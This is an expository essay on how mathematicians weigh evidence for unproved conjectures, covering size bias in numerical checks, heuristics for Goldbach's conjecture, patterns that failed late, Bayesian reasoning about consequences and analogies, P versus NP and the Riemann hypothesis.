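Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, asks readers to imagine that all they know about Goldbach's conjecture is that it holds up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, and all they know about the identity sin²θ + cos²θ = 1 is that it holds for 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> angles drawn at random from the full circle. Paseau expects most people to find the evidence for the identity stronger, because the angles come from the whole range.

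Sean Walsh and Daniel Waxman objected that scientific samples are also biased, since everything we observe is close to us in space and time. Baker answers that we have no prior reason to think closeness to us affects how physical objects behave, but we do know that a number's size affects its properties. Paseau has some sympathy with the objection but doesn't think it settles the question. He argues that size bias often doesn't matter, because mathematicians usually know more than a list of checked cases.

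Mathematicians sometimes know that a claim holds for all sufficiently large numbers, so checking the finitely many remaining cases would complete a proof. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. One of the first explicit values for "sufficiently large" was 3 to the power 3<sup>15</sup>, which has nearly seven million digits. Harald Helfgott lowered it to 10<sup>27</sup> in 2013. Computers had already checked all the smaller cases, so this proved the claim for every odd number from 7 onwards.

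More often, mathematicians have some idea of where an exception would be. For Goldbach's conjecture, it would probably be among the small numbers, which have few ways of being a sum of two primes. The same is true of Adrien-Marie Legendre's conjecture that there is always a prime between consecutive squares, because there are roughly *N*/ln *N* primes between *N*² and (*N* + 1)², where ln is the natural logarithm, and this grows with *N*. Paseau compares such a conjecture to a climber who has got past the steepest part of the mountain. But checking small numbers doesn't test the conjecture that every perfect number (one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3) is even, because Pascal Ochem and Michaël Rao showed in 2012 that any odd perfect number must exceed 10<sup>1500</sup>.

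Paseau also argues more abstractly that most of the support must come from early cases. If each new case adds some support, but the total can never exceed 1, then the total must level off. So for any small amount, there is a point after which all the remaining cases together add less than that amount.

He gives a numerical example in which the chance that case *i* holds, counting from *i* = 0, is (1/2) to the power 1/3<sup>*i*+1</sup>. If the cases are independent, the chance that they all hold is the product of these chances, about 0.71. Checking one case raises it to 0.89, two to 0.96 and three to 0.99. More generally, a product of infinitely many such chances can be above zero only if they approach 1. Anyone who gives a universal claim a probability above zero must therefore think that each late case is very unlikely to fail.

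This refutes the view that larger cases are always better evidence. But it doesn't show how long the important early stretch is, and for some conjectures it could extend far beyond 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. In 2007, Baker would also have rejected the premise that each new case adds support.

In the 2024 paper, Baker still claims that the sample is biased, but he gives up his old conclusion and now thinks the bias helps. A thousand professional athletes are a biased sample of people, but they are a better test of a claim about the limits of human strength than a thousand people chosen at random. He thinks the numbers up to 1,000 are like the athletes. They include the smallest examples of most properties that mathematicians care about, and claims often fail at the extremes. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, has to exclude 2. They also include many unusual combinations of properties, such as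 every number that is both a square and a Fibonacci number (0, 1 and 144).

Baker adds that mathematicians almost always start with the smallest numbers and rarely sample larger ones at random. This habit is weak evidence for his view, because small numbers are also easier to calculate with. His main point is more convincing for claims that would fail because of some odd feature of an individual number. He allows that it doesn't apply when larger numbers are more likely to be counterexamples. For example, the claim that no number is a sum of two positive cubes in three different ways first fails at 87,539,319.

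### The evidence for Goldbach's conjecture

Mathematicians are confident in Goldbach's conjecture mainly because they can predict roughly how many ways there are to write an even number as a sum of two primes. The prediction treats the primes as if they were chosen at random.

By the prime number theorem, about one in ln *N* of the numbers near *N* is prime. To write *N* as a sum of two primes, we need a number *p* up to *N*/2 such that *p* and *N* − *p* are both prime. If each were prime with probability 1/ln *N*, independently of the other, we would expect *N*/(2 ln² *N*) of the *N*/2 candidates to work. For *N* = 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, ln *N* is about 42.8, so the estimate is about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> ways.

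This estimate is crude because *p* and *N* − *p* are related. If *p* is odd, so is *N* − *p*, which makes it more likely to be prime. If *N* is a multiple of 3 and *p* is not, then *N* − *p* can't be a multiple of 3. If *N* is not a multiple of 3, then *N* − *p* is a multiple of 3 whenever *p* leaves the same remainder as *N* on division by 3, as about half of all primes do. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, points out that even multiples of 3 should therefore have about twice as many ways, on average, to be written as a sum of two primes as other even numbers do. For example, 96 has seven and 98 has only three.

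Hardy and Littlewood corrected for all the primes at once. In the version that Oliveira e Silva uses, the number of ways is about

0.66 × *N* / (ln *N* × (ln *N* − 2)),

multiplied by (*q* − 1)/(*q* − 2) for each odd prime *q* that divides *N*. The table compares both estimates with the actual counts for some powers of ten.

| *N* | Crude estimate | Hardy–Littlewood | Actual number of ways |
|---|---|---|---|
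| 100 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 26 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 133 | 127 |
| 100,000 | 377 | 804 | 810 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,620 | 5,392 | 5,402 |

The only odd prime that divides 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> is 5, as with the powers of ten. The corrected formula gives about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> ways to write it as a sum of two primes, nearly double the crude figure. *Goldbach conjecture verification* compares the counts with a slightly refined formula for every even number up to 2<sup>40</sup>, about a trillion. When *p* + *q* and *q* + *p* are counted separately, the error is never more than 401,900. Numbers near the top of that range have at least about two billion ways, so the formula is wrong by at most about 0.02% there.

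Gowers thinks this match leaves "virtually no room for doubt", and he gives two reasons why it is stronger evidence than just checking that each even number is a sum of two primes. The random model applies to much more than Goldbach's conjecture, so it had more opportunities to fail. Its predictions are also precise, so they could easily have been wrong, whereas 1,000,000 would pass the simpler check whether it was a sum of two primes in 5,402 ways or 3.

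An exception just above 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> would need all of those ways to be missing. In the random model, the chance of that is roughly *e*<sup>−*k*</sup>, where *k* is the expected number of ways. Even with the crude estimate for *k*, this is about one in 10 to the power 470 trillion. The chance falls so quickly as the numbers grow that including every larger even number makes the total only about two thousand times larger.

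That figure shouldn't be used as a credence, because it assumes that the model is right, and because the primes aren't actually random. The real doubt is whether some unknown pattern could make the model fail completely for one particular number. The pattern would have to make *N* − *p* composite for all of the about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> primes *p* up to half of 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, while leaving the counts for checked numbers almost exactly as predicted.

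Mathematicians have also proved results that limit what such a pattern could do. Besides the theorem about three primes, Paseau lists a theorem that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. The Hardy–Littlewood formula is a theorem for sums of three or more primes. The share of even numbers up to *N* that are exceptions shrinks to zero as *N* grows. Hardy and Littlewood showed in 1924 that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, the number of exceptions up to *N* grows not much faster than the square root of *N*. The proof of November 2026 made this result unconditional. These results don't rule out the existence of an exception, but they do rule out any pattern that would produce a lot of them.

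### Patterns that broke late

Pólya's conjecture of 1919 also passed a long check, but it was false. Pólya proposed that for every *n* from 2 onwards, at least half of the numbers up to *n* have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately (so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). C. B. Haselgrove disproved this in 1958. R. Sherman Lehman found a specific counterexample in 1960, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest is 906,150,257, about 600,000 times as far as Pólya had checked.

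Baker describes a heuristic argument that seemed to support Pólya's conjecture. Every prime has an odd number of prime factors (one), and composite numbers seem equally likely to have an odd or an even number, so numbers with an odd number should be in the majority. But a precise check would have exposed the mistake early. There are 25 primes up to 100, so if composites were evenly split, numbers with an odd number of prime factors would outnumber the rest by about 25 in that range. They outnumber them by only 2, because 48 of the 74 composites up to 100 have an even number of prime factors. Mathematicians also had a theoretical reason to doubt the conjecture, because it implies certain exact relations between the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that they considered unlikely.

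Franz Mertens made a related conjecture in 1897. Each positive whole number scores 0 if a prime divides it more than once, and otherwise +1 if it has an even number of prime factors or −1 if it has an odd number. Mertens checked up to 10,000 and conjectured that the running total of the scores up to *n* never exceeds √*n* in size. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985 without finding a specific *n* where it fails. Greg Hurst later computed the totals up to 10<sup>16</sup> and found no failure.

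Mathematicians had grounds to doubt Mertens's conjecture despite all the successful checks. If the scores were coin flips, their total would typically be about as large as √*n*, and with probability 1 it would exceed √*n* infinitely often. The same kind of reasoning from a random model makes mathematicians confident in Goldbach's conjecture.

The best-known late exception concerns π(*x*), the number of primes up to *x*, and its estimate li(*x*), the integral of 1/ln *t* up to *x*. There are 78,498 primes up to one million, and li(*x*) gives about 78,628. In every case anyone had counted, li(*x*) was too high. But Littlewood proved in 1914 that li(*x*) − π(*x*) changes sign infinitely often. Paseau puts the first change at no later than about 1.4 × 10<sup>316</sup>.

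Mathematicians understand why li(*x*) overestimates the number of primes up to *x* for so long. The estimate is normally too high by about √*x*/ln *x*, and the irregularities in the primes are usually about the same size or smaller. Littlewood showed that the irregularities sometimes exceed this bias by a factor that grows like ln ln ln *x*. This factor has no upper limit, but it is only about 1.3 at 10<sup>18</sup> and 1.9 at 10<sup>316</sup>.

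Baker used this example in 2007 to argue that *all* minute numbers might differ from larger ones. The best bound then known for the first sign change, if the Riemann hypothesis were false, was too large to be minute. William D'Alessandro pointed out that the example no longer works, because Yannick Saouter and Patrick Demichel proved in 2010 that the change happens by a little over 10<sup>316</sup>, which is minute. Baker agrees, and he has no other example. But this doesn't much help anyone who relies on checked cases alone, because computers can't count primes up to 10<sup>316</sup>.

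### Telling when a finite check is informative

Gowers objects to Baker's original argument because whether small cases are misleading depends on the problem. He might be very convinced by learning that some simple quantity for networks of *n* points had a maximum of *n* − 1 for every *n* up to 10, because a more complicated rule would almost certainly have given a different maximum for one of those cases. If he knew only that Goldbach's conjecture held up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, he would think it probably true but worry that it was one of the rare problems with a huge first exception.

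Let *h* be the probability that the conjecture, if false, has an exception in the range we check. A true conjecture always passes the check and a false one passes with probability 1 − *h*, so passing multiplies the odds in favour of the conjecture by 1/(1 − *h*). If *h* is 0.99, even odds become 100 to 1. If *h* is 0.01, they barely change, even if the check covered a quintillion cases. The number of cases matters only to the extent that it raises *h*, and the same is true of the number of tests a piece of software has passed.

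One way to estimate *h* is to record the margin by which each case passes and compare it with the irregularities that could erase it. For Goldbach's conjecture near 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, the margin is at least 10<sup>15</sup> ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes, while random scatter in the model is only tens of millions. The margin also grows faster than the scatter, so any exception would very probably have been a small number, and *h* is close to 1. For Pólya's conjecture, numbers with an odd count of prime factors lead those with an even count by only 14 at 1,000, while the sum of 1,000 coin flips, each scored +1 or −1, typically strays from zero by about 32. A margin that small could easily disappear later, so *h* was low for Pólya's check up to 1,500. Mertens's bound and the gap between li(*x*) and π(*x*) have the same weakness, because the margin and the irregularities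 grow at nearly the same rate.

When a claim has no margin to measure, we have to ask what an exception could look like. The number *e*<sup>π√163</sup> is not a whole number, but its first twelve decimal places are all 9s. It equals 640,320³ + 744 plus a series of extremely small terms, so the string of 9s has to end. Gowers contrasts this with the digits of π, which people have computed to 62.8 trillion places without finding any bias. A bias that first appeared after that point would be a pattern that starts late, and he finds it very hard to imagine what could produce one.

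## Bayesian updating on consequences, analogies and failed refutations

The calculation with *h* applies Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a credence in light of new evidence. The Hungarian mathematician George Pólya (1887–1985) described mathematicians' reasoning about unproved statements in roughly these terms in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). He collected patterns of inference from his own research and from Euler's, then restated them using probabilities. He thought the patterns determine whether confidence should go up or down, but that how far it moves may depend on the person.

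In *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, Corfield (2001) treats Pólya as the founder of a research programme that nobody had continued. He argues that a Bayesian account of science has to cover mathematics too, because scientists often rely on mathematics they are unsure of. In *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, Franklin (2020) makes a stronger claim than Pólya did, that logic fixes how strongly a given body of evidence supports a conjecture.

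### Checking consequences

Suppose a conjecture *A* implies a statement *B*, and *B* turns out to be true. In Pólya's patterns, *A* becomes much more credible if *B* was very improbable in itself, and only a little more credible if *B* was likely anyway.

Gowers derives both patterns from Bayes's theorem. Let P(*B*|¬*A*) be the credence that *B* would hold if *A* were false. There are two ways for *B* to be true: either *A* is true and *B* follows from it, or *A* is false and *B* happens to hold anyway. So

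P(*B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*|¬*A*) P(¬*A*).

The new credence in *A* is the first term's share of the total:

P(*A*|*B*) = P(*A*) / (P(*A*) + P(*B*|¬*A*) P(¬*A*)).

If the prior credence in *A* is 0.5 and P(*B*|¬*A*) is 0.01, the new credence is 0.5/0.505, or about 0.99. If P(*B*|¬*A*) is 0.9 instead, the new credence is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53.

Pólya made a mistake with this formula. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune about where Newton's theory of gravitation, applied to irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, had placed it. Pólya put the chance of such a close match at 1/180, assuming the planet could be anywhere on the circle where planets appear in the sky, and used this number for P(*B*). But the new credence in Newton's theory would then exceed 1 unless the old one had been below 1/180, which is absurd for such a well-tested theory. He concluded it was safer to avoid numbers. Corfield recounts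 that the physicist Edwin Jaynes found the error, which was that 1/180 is roughly P(*B*|¬*A*), the chance of a match if the theory is wrong. Anyone who trusted Newton's theory already expected the planet to be there, so P(*B*) was high.

Even P(*B*|¬*A*) depends on what else you know. Pólya estimated how much the icosahedron, which has 12 vertices, 30 edges and 20 faces, should raise confidence in Euler's formula for solids. About one in 60 of the triples of numbers from 1 to 30 satisfies the formula, so he thought a success should multiply the odds that it is true by about 60. Corfield objects that a better-informed person would have ruled out many of those triples in advance. Every edge has two ends and at least three edges meet at each vertex, so a solid has at least 1.5 times as many edges as vertices. It also has at least 1.5 times as many edges as faces, because each edge borders two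 faces and each face has at least three edges. If we count only triples that meet both conditions, the factor falls to about 37.

Some tests are almost worthless because *B* would hold whether or not *A* did. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated as "every non-trivial zero lies on the line with real part 1/2" or as "no point off the line is a non-trivial zero". These statements are equivalent, but they suggest different tests. You could find a zero and check that it is on the line, or pick a point off the line and check that it isn't a zero. A random point would almost certainly pass the second test even if the hypothesis were false, since the zeros are isolated points. Mazur (2012), in *Is it plausible?*, compares the second test to checking that all ravens are black by confirming that non-black things aren't ravens.

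Pólya's pattern can also fail when we learn more than *B*. Every multiple of 4 is even, so learning that an unknown number is even makes it more likely to be a multiple of 4. But in an example from Corfield, someone learns that the number is either 2 or 6, so it is even but not a multiple of 4. Bayes's theorem handles this correctly as long as we condition on everything we learned. Mazur describes a similar problem in research. A proof of a special case usually makes the general conjecture more credible, but if the proof breaks down outside the special case, the way it breaks down may be a hint that the conjecture is false there.

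### Reasoning by analogy

Pólya also held that a conjecture *A* becomes more credible when someone proves an analogous statement *B*. The formula above doesn't apply directly, because neither statement implies the other. His tentative justification was that both might follow from a more general statement *H*. Proving *B* then supports *H*, and *H* supports *A*.

For example, suppose your credence in *H* is 0.3, and you think that if *H* is false, *A* and *B* each have a 0.4 chance of being true, independently. Your credence in *A* is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. A proof of *B* raises your credence in *H* to 0.52 and in *A* to 0.71. But if your credence in *H* starts at only 0.05, the same proof raises your credence in *A* from 0.43 to just 0.47. So the analogy gives little support unless you already had a decent hope of a common explanation, and Pólya thought we should judge an analogy's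 strength by that hope.

Euler found the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … by an analogy of this kind. A polynomial whose value at 0 is 1 equals the product of the factors (1 − *x*/*r*), one for each root *r*. The function sin *x*/*x* is not a polynomial, but it tends to 1 at 0 and has roots at ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. Euler guessed that

sin *x*/*x* = (1 − *x*²/π²)(1 − *x*²/4π²)(1 − *x*²/9π²)…

The known series for sin *x*/*x* starts 1 − *x*²/6. Matching the *x*² terms gives the sum as π²/6. Corfield notes that the same rule fails for *e*<sup>*x*</sup>, which has no roots, and for tan *x*/*x*, which becomes infinite at some points. The analogy was good because sin *x*/*x* shares the features of polynomials that matter for the rule, but Euler couldn't be sure in advance which features those were.

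The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a test for mathematical analogies in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). An analogy is weak if the proof of the known statement depends on something the new setting is known to lack. Euler's analogy does rather badly on this test, because the usual proof for polynomials divides out one root at a time until none are left, and this never ends for sin *x*/*x*. Euler therefore had good reason to check the sum numerically.

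The most important analogy for the Riemann hypothesis comes from counting solutions of equations in modular arithmetic. For example, *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1 has eight solutions (*x*, *y*) if we treat numbers as equal when they leave the same remainder on division by 5. Geometers add a "point at infinity", which makes nine points. For a prime *p*, we expect about *p* + 1 points, or six here. The curve has its own zeta function, and the claim that all its zeros have real part 1/2 is equivalent to the claim that the count differs from *p* + 1 by at most 2√*p*. Here the difference is 3 and the limit is about 4.5. The ordinary Riemann hypothesis similarly limits the error in the estimated number of primes up to *x* to roughly √*x*.

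Helmut Hasse proved the statement for curves of this type in the 1930s, and André Weil proved it for all curves in the 1940s. Weil conjectured a version for higher-dimensional shapes, which Pierre Deligne proved in the 1970s. Corfield quotes the mathematician Christopher Deninger, who called the analogy with curves "certainly the best reason to believe" the original hypothesis. Franklin reports that not every expert thought the analogy was close. On Bartha's test, it looks promising but incomplete. One proof of Weil's theorem for curves uses a surface whose points are pairs of points on the curve, and in 2012 Mazur listed as an unanswered question whether ordinary number systems have anything like it.

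An analogy is more convincing when it leads to precise predictions. Around 1990, string theorists used a physical analogy to predict how many curves of each degree lie on the quintic threefold, a six-dimensional space. For degree 3, they predicted 317,206,375. The mathematicians Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme had computed a different number, but after they found and fixed an error in their program, their result matched the prediction exactly. A nine-digit match would be extremely unlikely if the physicists' method were unsound. Alexander Givental later proved the general formula, as Mazur notes.

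### Failed refutations and P versus NP

Mathematicians also gain confidence in a conjecture when people try to refute it and fail. Let *s* be the probability that a search would have found a counterexample if one existed. It plays the same role as *h*, but also covers searches that build constructions instead of checking cases in order. The formula for consequences applies, with 1 − *s* in place of P(*B*|¬*A*). With a prior of 0.7, a failed search raises the credence to 0.82 if *s* is 0.5, but only to 0.71 if *s* is 0.05. A second failed search with *s* = 0.5 would raise the credence from 0.82 to 0.90 if it was independent of the first, but would not change it if it repeated the first one's methods. A long history of failed refutations may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems. The Jacobian conjecture, about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, survived more than eighty years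 of attempts before a counterexample was found.

Confidence that P ≠ NP depends heavily on failed attempts to refute it. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can *check* a proposed solution in polynomial time. Some problems in NP are NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP, and so prove that P = NP.

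Aaronson, in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, a 2014 blog post, argued that the probability of P ≠ NP was closer to 99% than to 50%. Computer scientists had shown that tens of thousands of problems were NP-complete and that tens of thousands of others were in P or a close relative of it. If a single problem had turned out to be in both groups, P would equal NP. Some results came very close to this. In the set cover problem, the goal is to pick as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain all the numbers from 1 to *n*. A simple algorithm always gets within a factor of about ln *n* of the best answer. Other researchers proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of that factor, such as 0.99 ln *n*, is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient way to do it would give P = NP. If their proof had worked for ln *n* itself, P would equal NP. Aaronson described an "invisible electric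 fence" that keeps the two groups apart, even though the proofs on either side are unrelated.

Gowers discusses another example, 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each of the form "this or that or the other". Random values satisfy 7/8 of the conditions on average, and an efficient algorithm can guarantee that fraction. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, even when all the conditions can be satisfied at once.

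These near misses are strong evidence against a *simple* fast algorithm for NP-complete problems. If one existed, it would be surprising that so many people working on so many problems had never found it. But P would also equal NP if the fastest algorithm for 3-SAT took *n*<sup>1000</sup> steps and was too complicated for anyone to find. We would still expect to see the fence in that case, because crossing it would let us combine a known algorithm with a known hardness proof to get a fairly simple algorithm for 3-SAT, and no such algorithm would exist.

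Lipton (2014), in *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?*, a reply written with Ken Regan, makes the related point that most people who looked for algorithms wanted practical ones and cared little about the difference between *n*<sup>20</sup> and 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. The post also quotes the physicist Aram Harrow, who noticed that most known algorithms exploit just a few kinds of structure. Either there are no other useful kinds, or researchers have all had similar training and keep trying the same ideas. If training is the reason, their thousands of failures are far from independent.

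Suppose you start with a credence of 0.7 that P ≠ NP, 0.2 that P = NP with a simple algorithm, and 0.1 that P = NP with only monstrous ones. Suppose also that the search so far had a 0.99 chance of finding a simple algorithm if one existed, but no chance of finding a monstrous one. Its failure raises your credence in P ≠ NP to 0.87, and no further search of the same kind could raise it past 0.875. To reach 0.99, you would have to think at the start that P ≠ NP was about a hundred times as likely as a monstrous algorithm. Aaronson thought something like this, because he found it unnatural for P to split into problems with reasonable algorithms and problems with only monstrous ones. He may well be right, but this is a judgement about what mathematics is like and doesn't come from the near misses.

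Lipton and Regan also tried to test the fence argument on a settled question. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, and his method extends to a larger class called semidefinite programs. Lipton and Regan asked whether a similar fence might have convinced people before 1979 that semidefinite programs were not in P. But a reader pointed out that their examples lie on the boundary between semidefinite programs and NP-complete problems, which is where Aaronson had already put the fence. The two didn't find a case where this kind of evidence had misled anyone.

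Gowers is less confident that factoring large numbers is hard. Factoring is in NP but is probably not NP-complete, and surprising algorithms already solve it much faster than trying every factor. Graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure, is also in NP and probably not NP-complete. László Babai found an unexpectedly fast algorithm for it, and Gowers takes this analogy as a reason to be more cautious about assuming that factoring is hard.

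### The evidence for the Riemann hypothesis before its proof

Before November 2026, mathematicians had unusually varied reasons to believe the Riemann hypothesis. Gowers wrote in 2023 that he would give it at least a 90% chance of being true.

Jørgen Gram had found 15 zeros on the line by 1903, and in 2020 David Platt and Tim Trudgian verified that every zero up to height 3 × 10<sup>12</sup>, about 12 trillion of them, lies on it. Corfield points out that 100 million more zeros of the same kind would have added very little evidence. Enrico Bombieri, who wrote the official description of the problem for its million-dollar prize, thought a counterexample was most likely near the rare places where the zeta function is unusually large on the line. Andrew Odlyzko had examined 175 million zeros around the 10<sup>20</sup>th and found no counterexample. He had searched regions where one seemed more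 likely, so his search had a higher *s*, in the terms used above, for its size.

Bombieri also cited theorems that at least 40% of the zeros are on the line and that zeros far from it are rare. Gowers argues that the 40% result suggests all the zeros are on the line because the zeta function arises very naturally, so its zeros should form a natural-looking set. They might all be on the line or be scattered around it, but it is hard to think of a natural reason for most to be exactly on it and a few to be off it.

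The hypothesis also follows from the idea that primes behave as randomly as possible. Arnaud Denjoy observed that if the +1s and −1s in Mertens's scores behaved like coin flips, their running total up to *n* would grow more slowly than any power of *n* with an exponent above 1/2. That growth limit is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Franklin considers this one of the strongest arguments for the hypothesis, much stronger than the count of zeros.

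Mertens's own conjecture was stricter, and it would have implied the Riemann hypothesis. Its refutation in 1985 therefore removed one possible reason for the hypothesis to be true. Another of Pólya's patterns is that if *B* implies *A* and *B* turns out to be false, *A* becomes less credible. The new credence in *A* is (P(*A*) − P(*B*)) / (1 − P(*B*)). Someone who gave the Riemann hypothesis a credence of 0.9 and Mertens's conjecture 0.05 would have dropped only to about 0.895 on the Riemann hypothesis.

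Peter Sarnak, another leading number theorist, pointed out in 2012 that mathematicians had since proved many consequences of the hypothesis without assuming it, and had disproved none. An early example was the prime number theorem, proved in 1896. Franklin thinks this theorem gave the hypothesis only moderate support, because the hypothesis implies so much more. Sarnak also cited a link with random matrices, which are grids of numbers chosen by chance. The spacing of the zeros closely matches that of the eigenvalues, or characteristic numbers, of these matrices. The link led to detailed predictions about the zeros that nobody would otherwise have guessed, and computations supported them.

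Odlyzko was agnostic despite his own computations. He found that the zeta function approaches its long-run behaviour so slowly that even the neighbourhood of the 10<sup>20</sup>th zero doesn't show what happens much higher up. Some of the relevant quantities grow like ln ln *t* at height *t*, which is about 3.4 at 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> and only 3.8 at 10<sup>20</sup>. Franklin adds the precedent of li(*x*), where the exception comes very late. These are good reasons to distrust a search for zeros off the line, and they weaken the numerical evidence for the link with random matrices. They don't affect the theorems about curves or the consequences that mathematicians had proved. Bombieri thought a counterexample would "create havoc in the distribution of prime numbers", while Odlyzko would not have been especially surprised by one.

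In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered the proof of another consequence, that the real parts of all the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. Someone at 0.9 on the full hypothesis, who gave the weaker one a 0.3 chance of being true if the full one was false, would have had reason to raise their credence to 0.97. A proof of the full hypothesis came a month later. It confirmed Bombieri's expectation that there was no counterexample, but the truth of one statement can't show whether 0.6 or 0.99 was the more reasonable credence in it.

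### Evidence that overlaps or is already known

The strengths of separate pieces of evidence can be multiplied together only if the pieces are independent. Suppose each of three findings is ten times as likely if a conjecture is true as if it is false. If they are independent, they turn even odds into 1,000 to 1. If all three would follow from a single fact that could hold without the conjecture, they may give only 10 to 1. The link with random matrices and the analogy with curves overlap, because the zeros of zeta functions of curves have the same random-matrix statistics, as Nicholas Katz and Sarnak showed. Mathematicians can also miss a dependence in their own calculations. Mazur recalls that Emil Artin predicted how often a given number has a certain property relative to a prime by multiplying the probabilities of separate conditions. Artin later realised that some of the conditions were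 related and changed the conjecture.

A conjecture can also gain support from something people already knew. Euler conjectured that every number of the form 8*n* + 3 is a square plus twice a prime. For example, 19 = 3² + 2 × 5. Mazur, who treats the conjecture as unproved in 2012, explains that Euler believed it partly because it implies that every whole number is a sum of three triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). The prime in Euler's conjecture always leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so it is a sum of two squares, *u*² + *v*². Twice the prime is then (*u* + *v*)² + (*u* − *v*)², which makes 8*n* + 3 a sum of three odd squares. Every odd square is 1 more than 8 times a triangular number, so *n* is a sum of three triangular numbers. For example, 19 = 9 + 9 + 1 gives 2 = 1 + 1 + 0.

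But Euler already believed the claim about triangular numbers. If he had been certain of it, P(*B*) would have been 1 and Bayes's theorem would have left his credence in the conjecture unchanged. This is the problem of old evidence again. Garber's solution is to update on the discovery that *A* implies *B*, but that isn't enough by itself. Suppose *A* has credence 0.5 and *B* has 0.95, and they seem unrelated. If all we learn is that *A* can't be true while *B* is false, we rule out one way for *A* to be true, and its credence falls to 0.487.

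A better answer is that Euler's derivation was a test. He didn't know beforehand what his conjecture would imply about triangular numbers, and if the conjecture had been false, it might have implied something he knew was wrong. We can replace P(*B*|¬*A*) with *r*, the probability that a false conjecture would have passed the test. This explains why Euler became more confident, but someone still has to estimate *r*.

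### Whose probabilities?

Every calculation so far has started from probabilities that somebody had to supply. Gowers acknowledges that Bayes's theorem can't explain where they come from, because it has probabilities on both sides. Shalizi's *Bayesianism in Math* (2021) objects that mathematicians have to make up a number for how likely the known results would be if the conjecture were false, because they can't list all the ways it could be false. Shalizi also points out that a coherent reasoner gives every theorem probability 1. Corfield drops this assumption of logical omniscience, but, as Shalizi complains, he doesn't say which mathematical theory should replace ordinary probability.

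Franklin replies that there can be more than one logical relation between the same statements. Before the Greeks proved that equilateral triangles have equal angles, people could have measured many equilateral triangles and inferred that the next one would have equal angles too. The later proof didn't show that this was bad reasoning. Franklin seems right about evidence, but his reply doesn't answer Shalizi's technical point. He still needs either different laws of probability or a different kind of number.

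He doesn't need exact numbers, because he thinks the qualitative patterns matter more and that we can often just see that a statement is unlikely. But simple rules for choosing a prior can give strange results. Laplace's rule of succession treats cases like draws from a bag whose contents we know nothing about. After *m* successes and no failures, it gives a probability of (*m* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 1) that the next *n* cases all succeed. After a million successes, the chance that the next million also succeed is only about one half, and the chance that all later cases succeed is zero. Mathematicians don't reason like this about a conjecture, because they always know something about the subject.

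Corfield gives an example of how much this knowledge matters. John McKay noticed that 196,884, a coefficient in a function from the nineteenth-century theory of elliptic curves, is one more than 196,883. Apart from a trivial case, 196,883 is the smallest number of dimensions in which the Monster, an enormous group of symmetries, can act. People told McKay he was talking nonsense. But the next coefficient is 21,493,760, which equals 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1, and 21,296,876 is the Monster's next such dimension. After one or two more matches, a connection was nearly certain, and Richard Borcherds later proved it. When Corfield showed these sums to people who weren't mathematicians, they were unimpressed, partly because later sums use some of the dimensions more than once. Mathematicians expect this repetition, because larger representations of a group are built from copies of smaller ones.

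Franklin can easily explain this disagreement, since the two audiences had different background knowledge and so different evidence. He has more trouble explaining why two experts who know the same things still disagree, as Bombieri and Odlyzko seem to have done. If logical probabilities are objective, at least one of them misjudged the evidence. Pólya thought such differences could rest on "inarticulate grounds" built up over a career, and that neither expert had to be wrong. Franklin could count those grounds as further evidence, but then two people would almost never have the same evidence, and the claim that there is one correct credence for given evidence would do little to settle their disagreements.

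People who start with different probabilities for *A* would come to agree if the evidence were strong enough. If P(*B*|¬*A*) is 0.001, someone who starts at 0.1 moves to 0.99 and someone who starts at 0.9 moves to 0.9999. They converge only if both accept the 0.001. Odlyzko's doubts were about this kind of probability, namely how likely the computations were to come out as they did if the hypothesis was false. More computations of the same kind would not have resolved those doubts.

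Jaynes wanted to build a machine that would reason by fixed rules and reach the same credences as any other machine with the same information. Pólya was wrong to say that one could "never build a machine that will draw plausible inferences" because machines, unlike people, have no background. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A system trained on mathematical writing also has a background of a sort. But if Pólya was right that the strength of an inference can depend on background, two AI systems with different training could assign different credences to the same conjecture on the same evidence. We could not use Bayes's theorem to decide which one to trust, and would have to compare their records on earlier conjectures.

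## Confidence as a judgement about whether reasons exist

Bayes's theorem also leaves open what a probability means when a statement is already definitely true or false. Gowers compares such a statement to a coin that someone has tossed and covered with a hand. The coin has landed, but it still makes sense to give heads a probability of 1/2, because we see the toss as one of many, about half of which come up heads.

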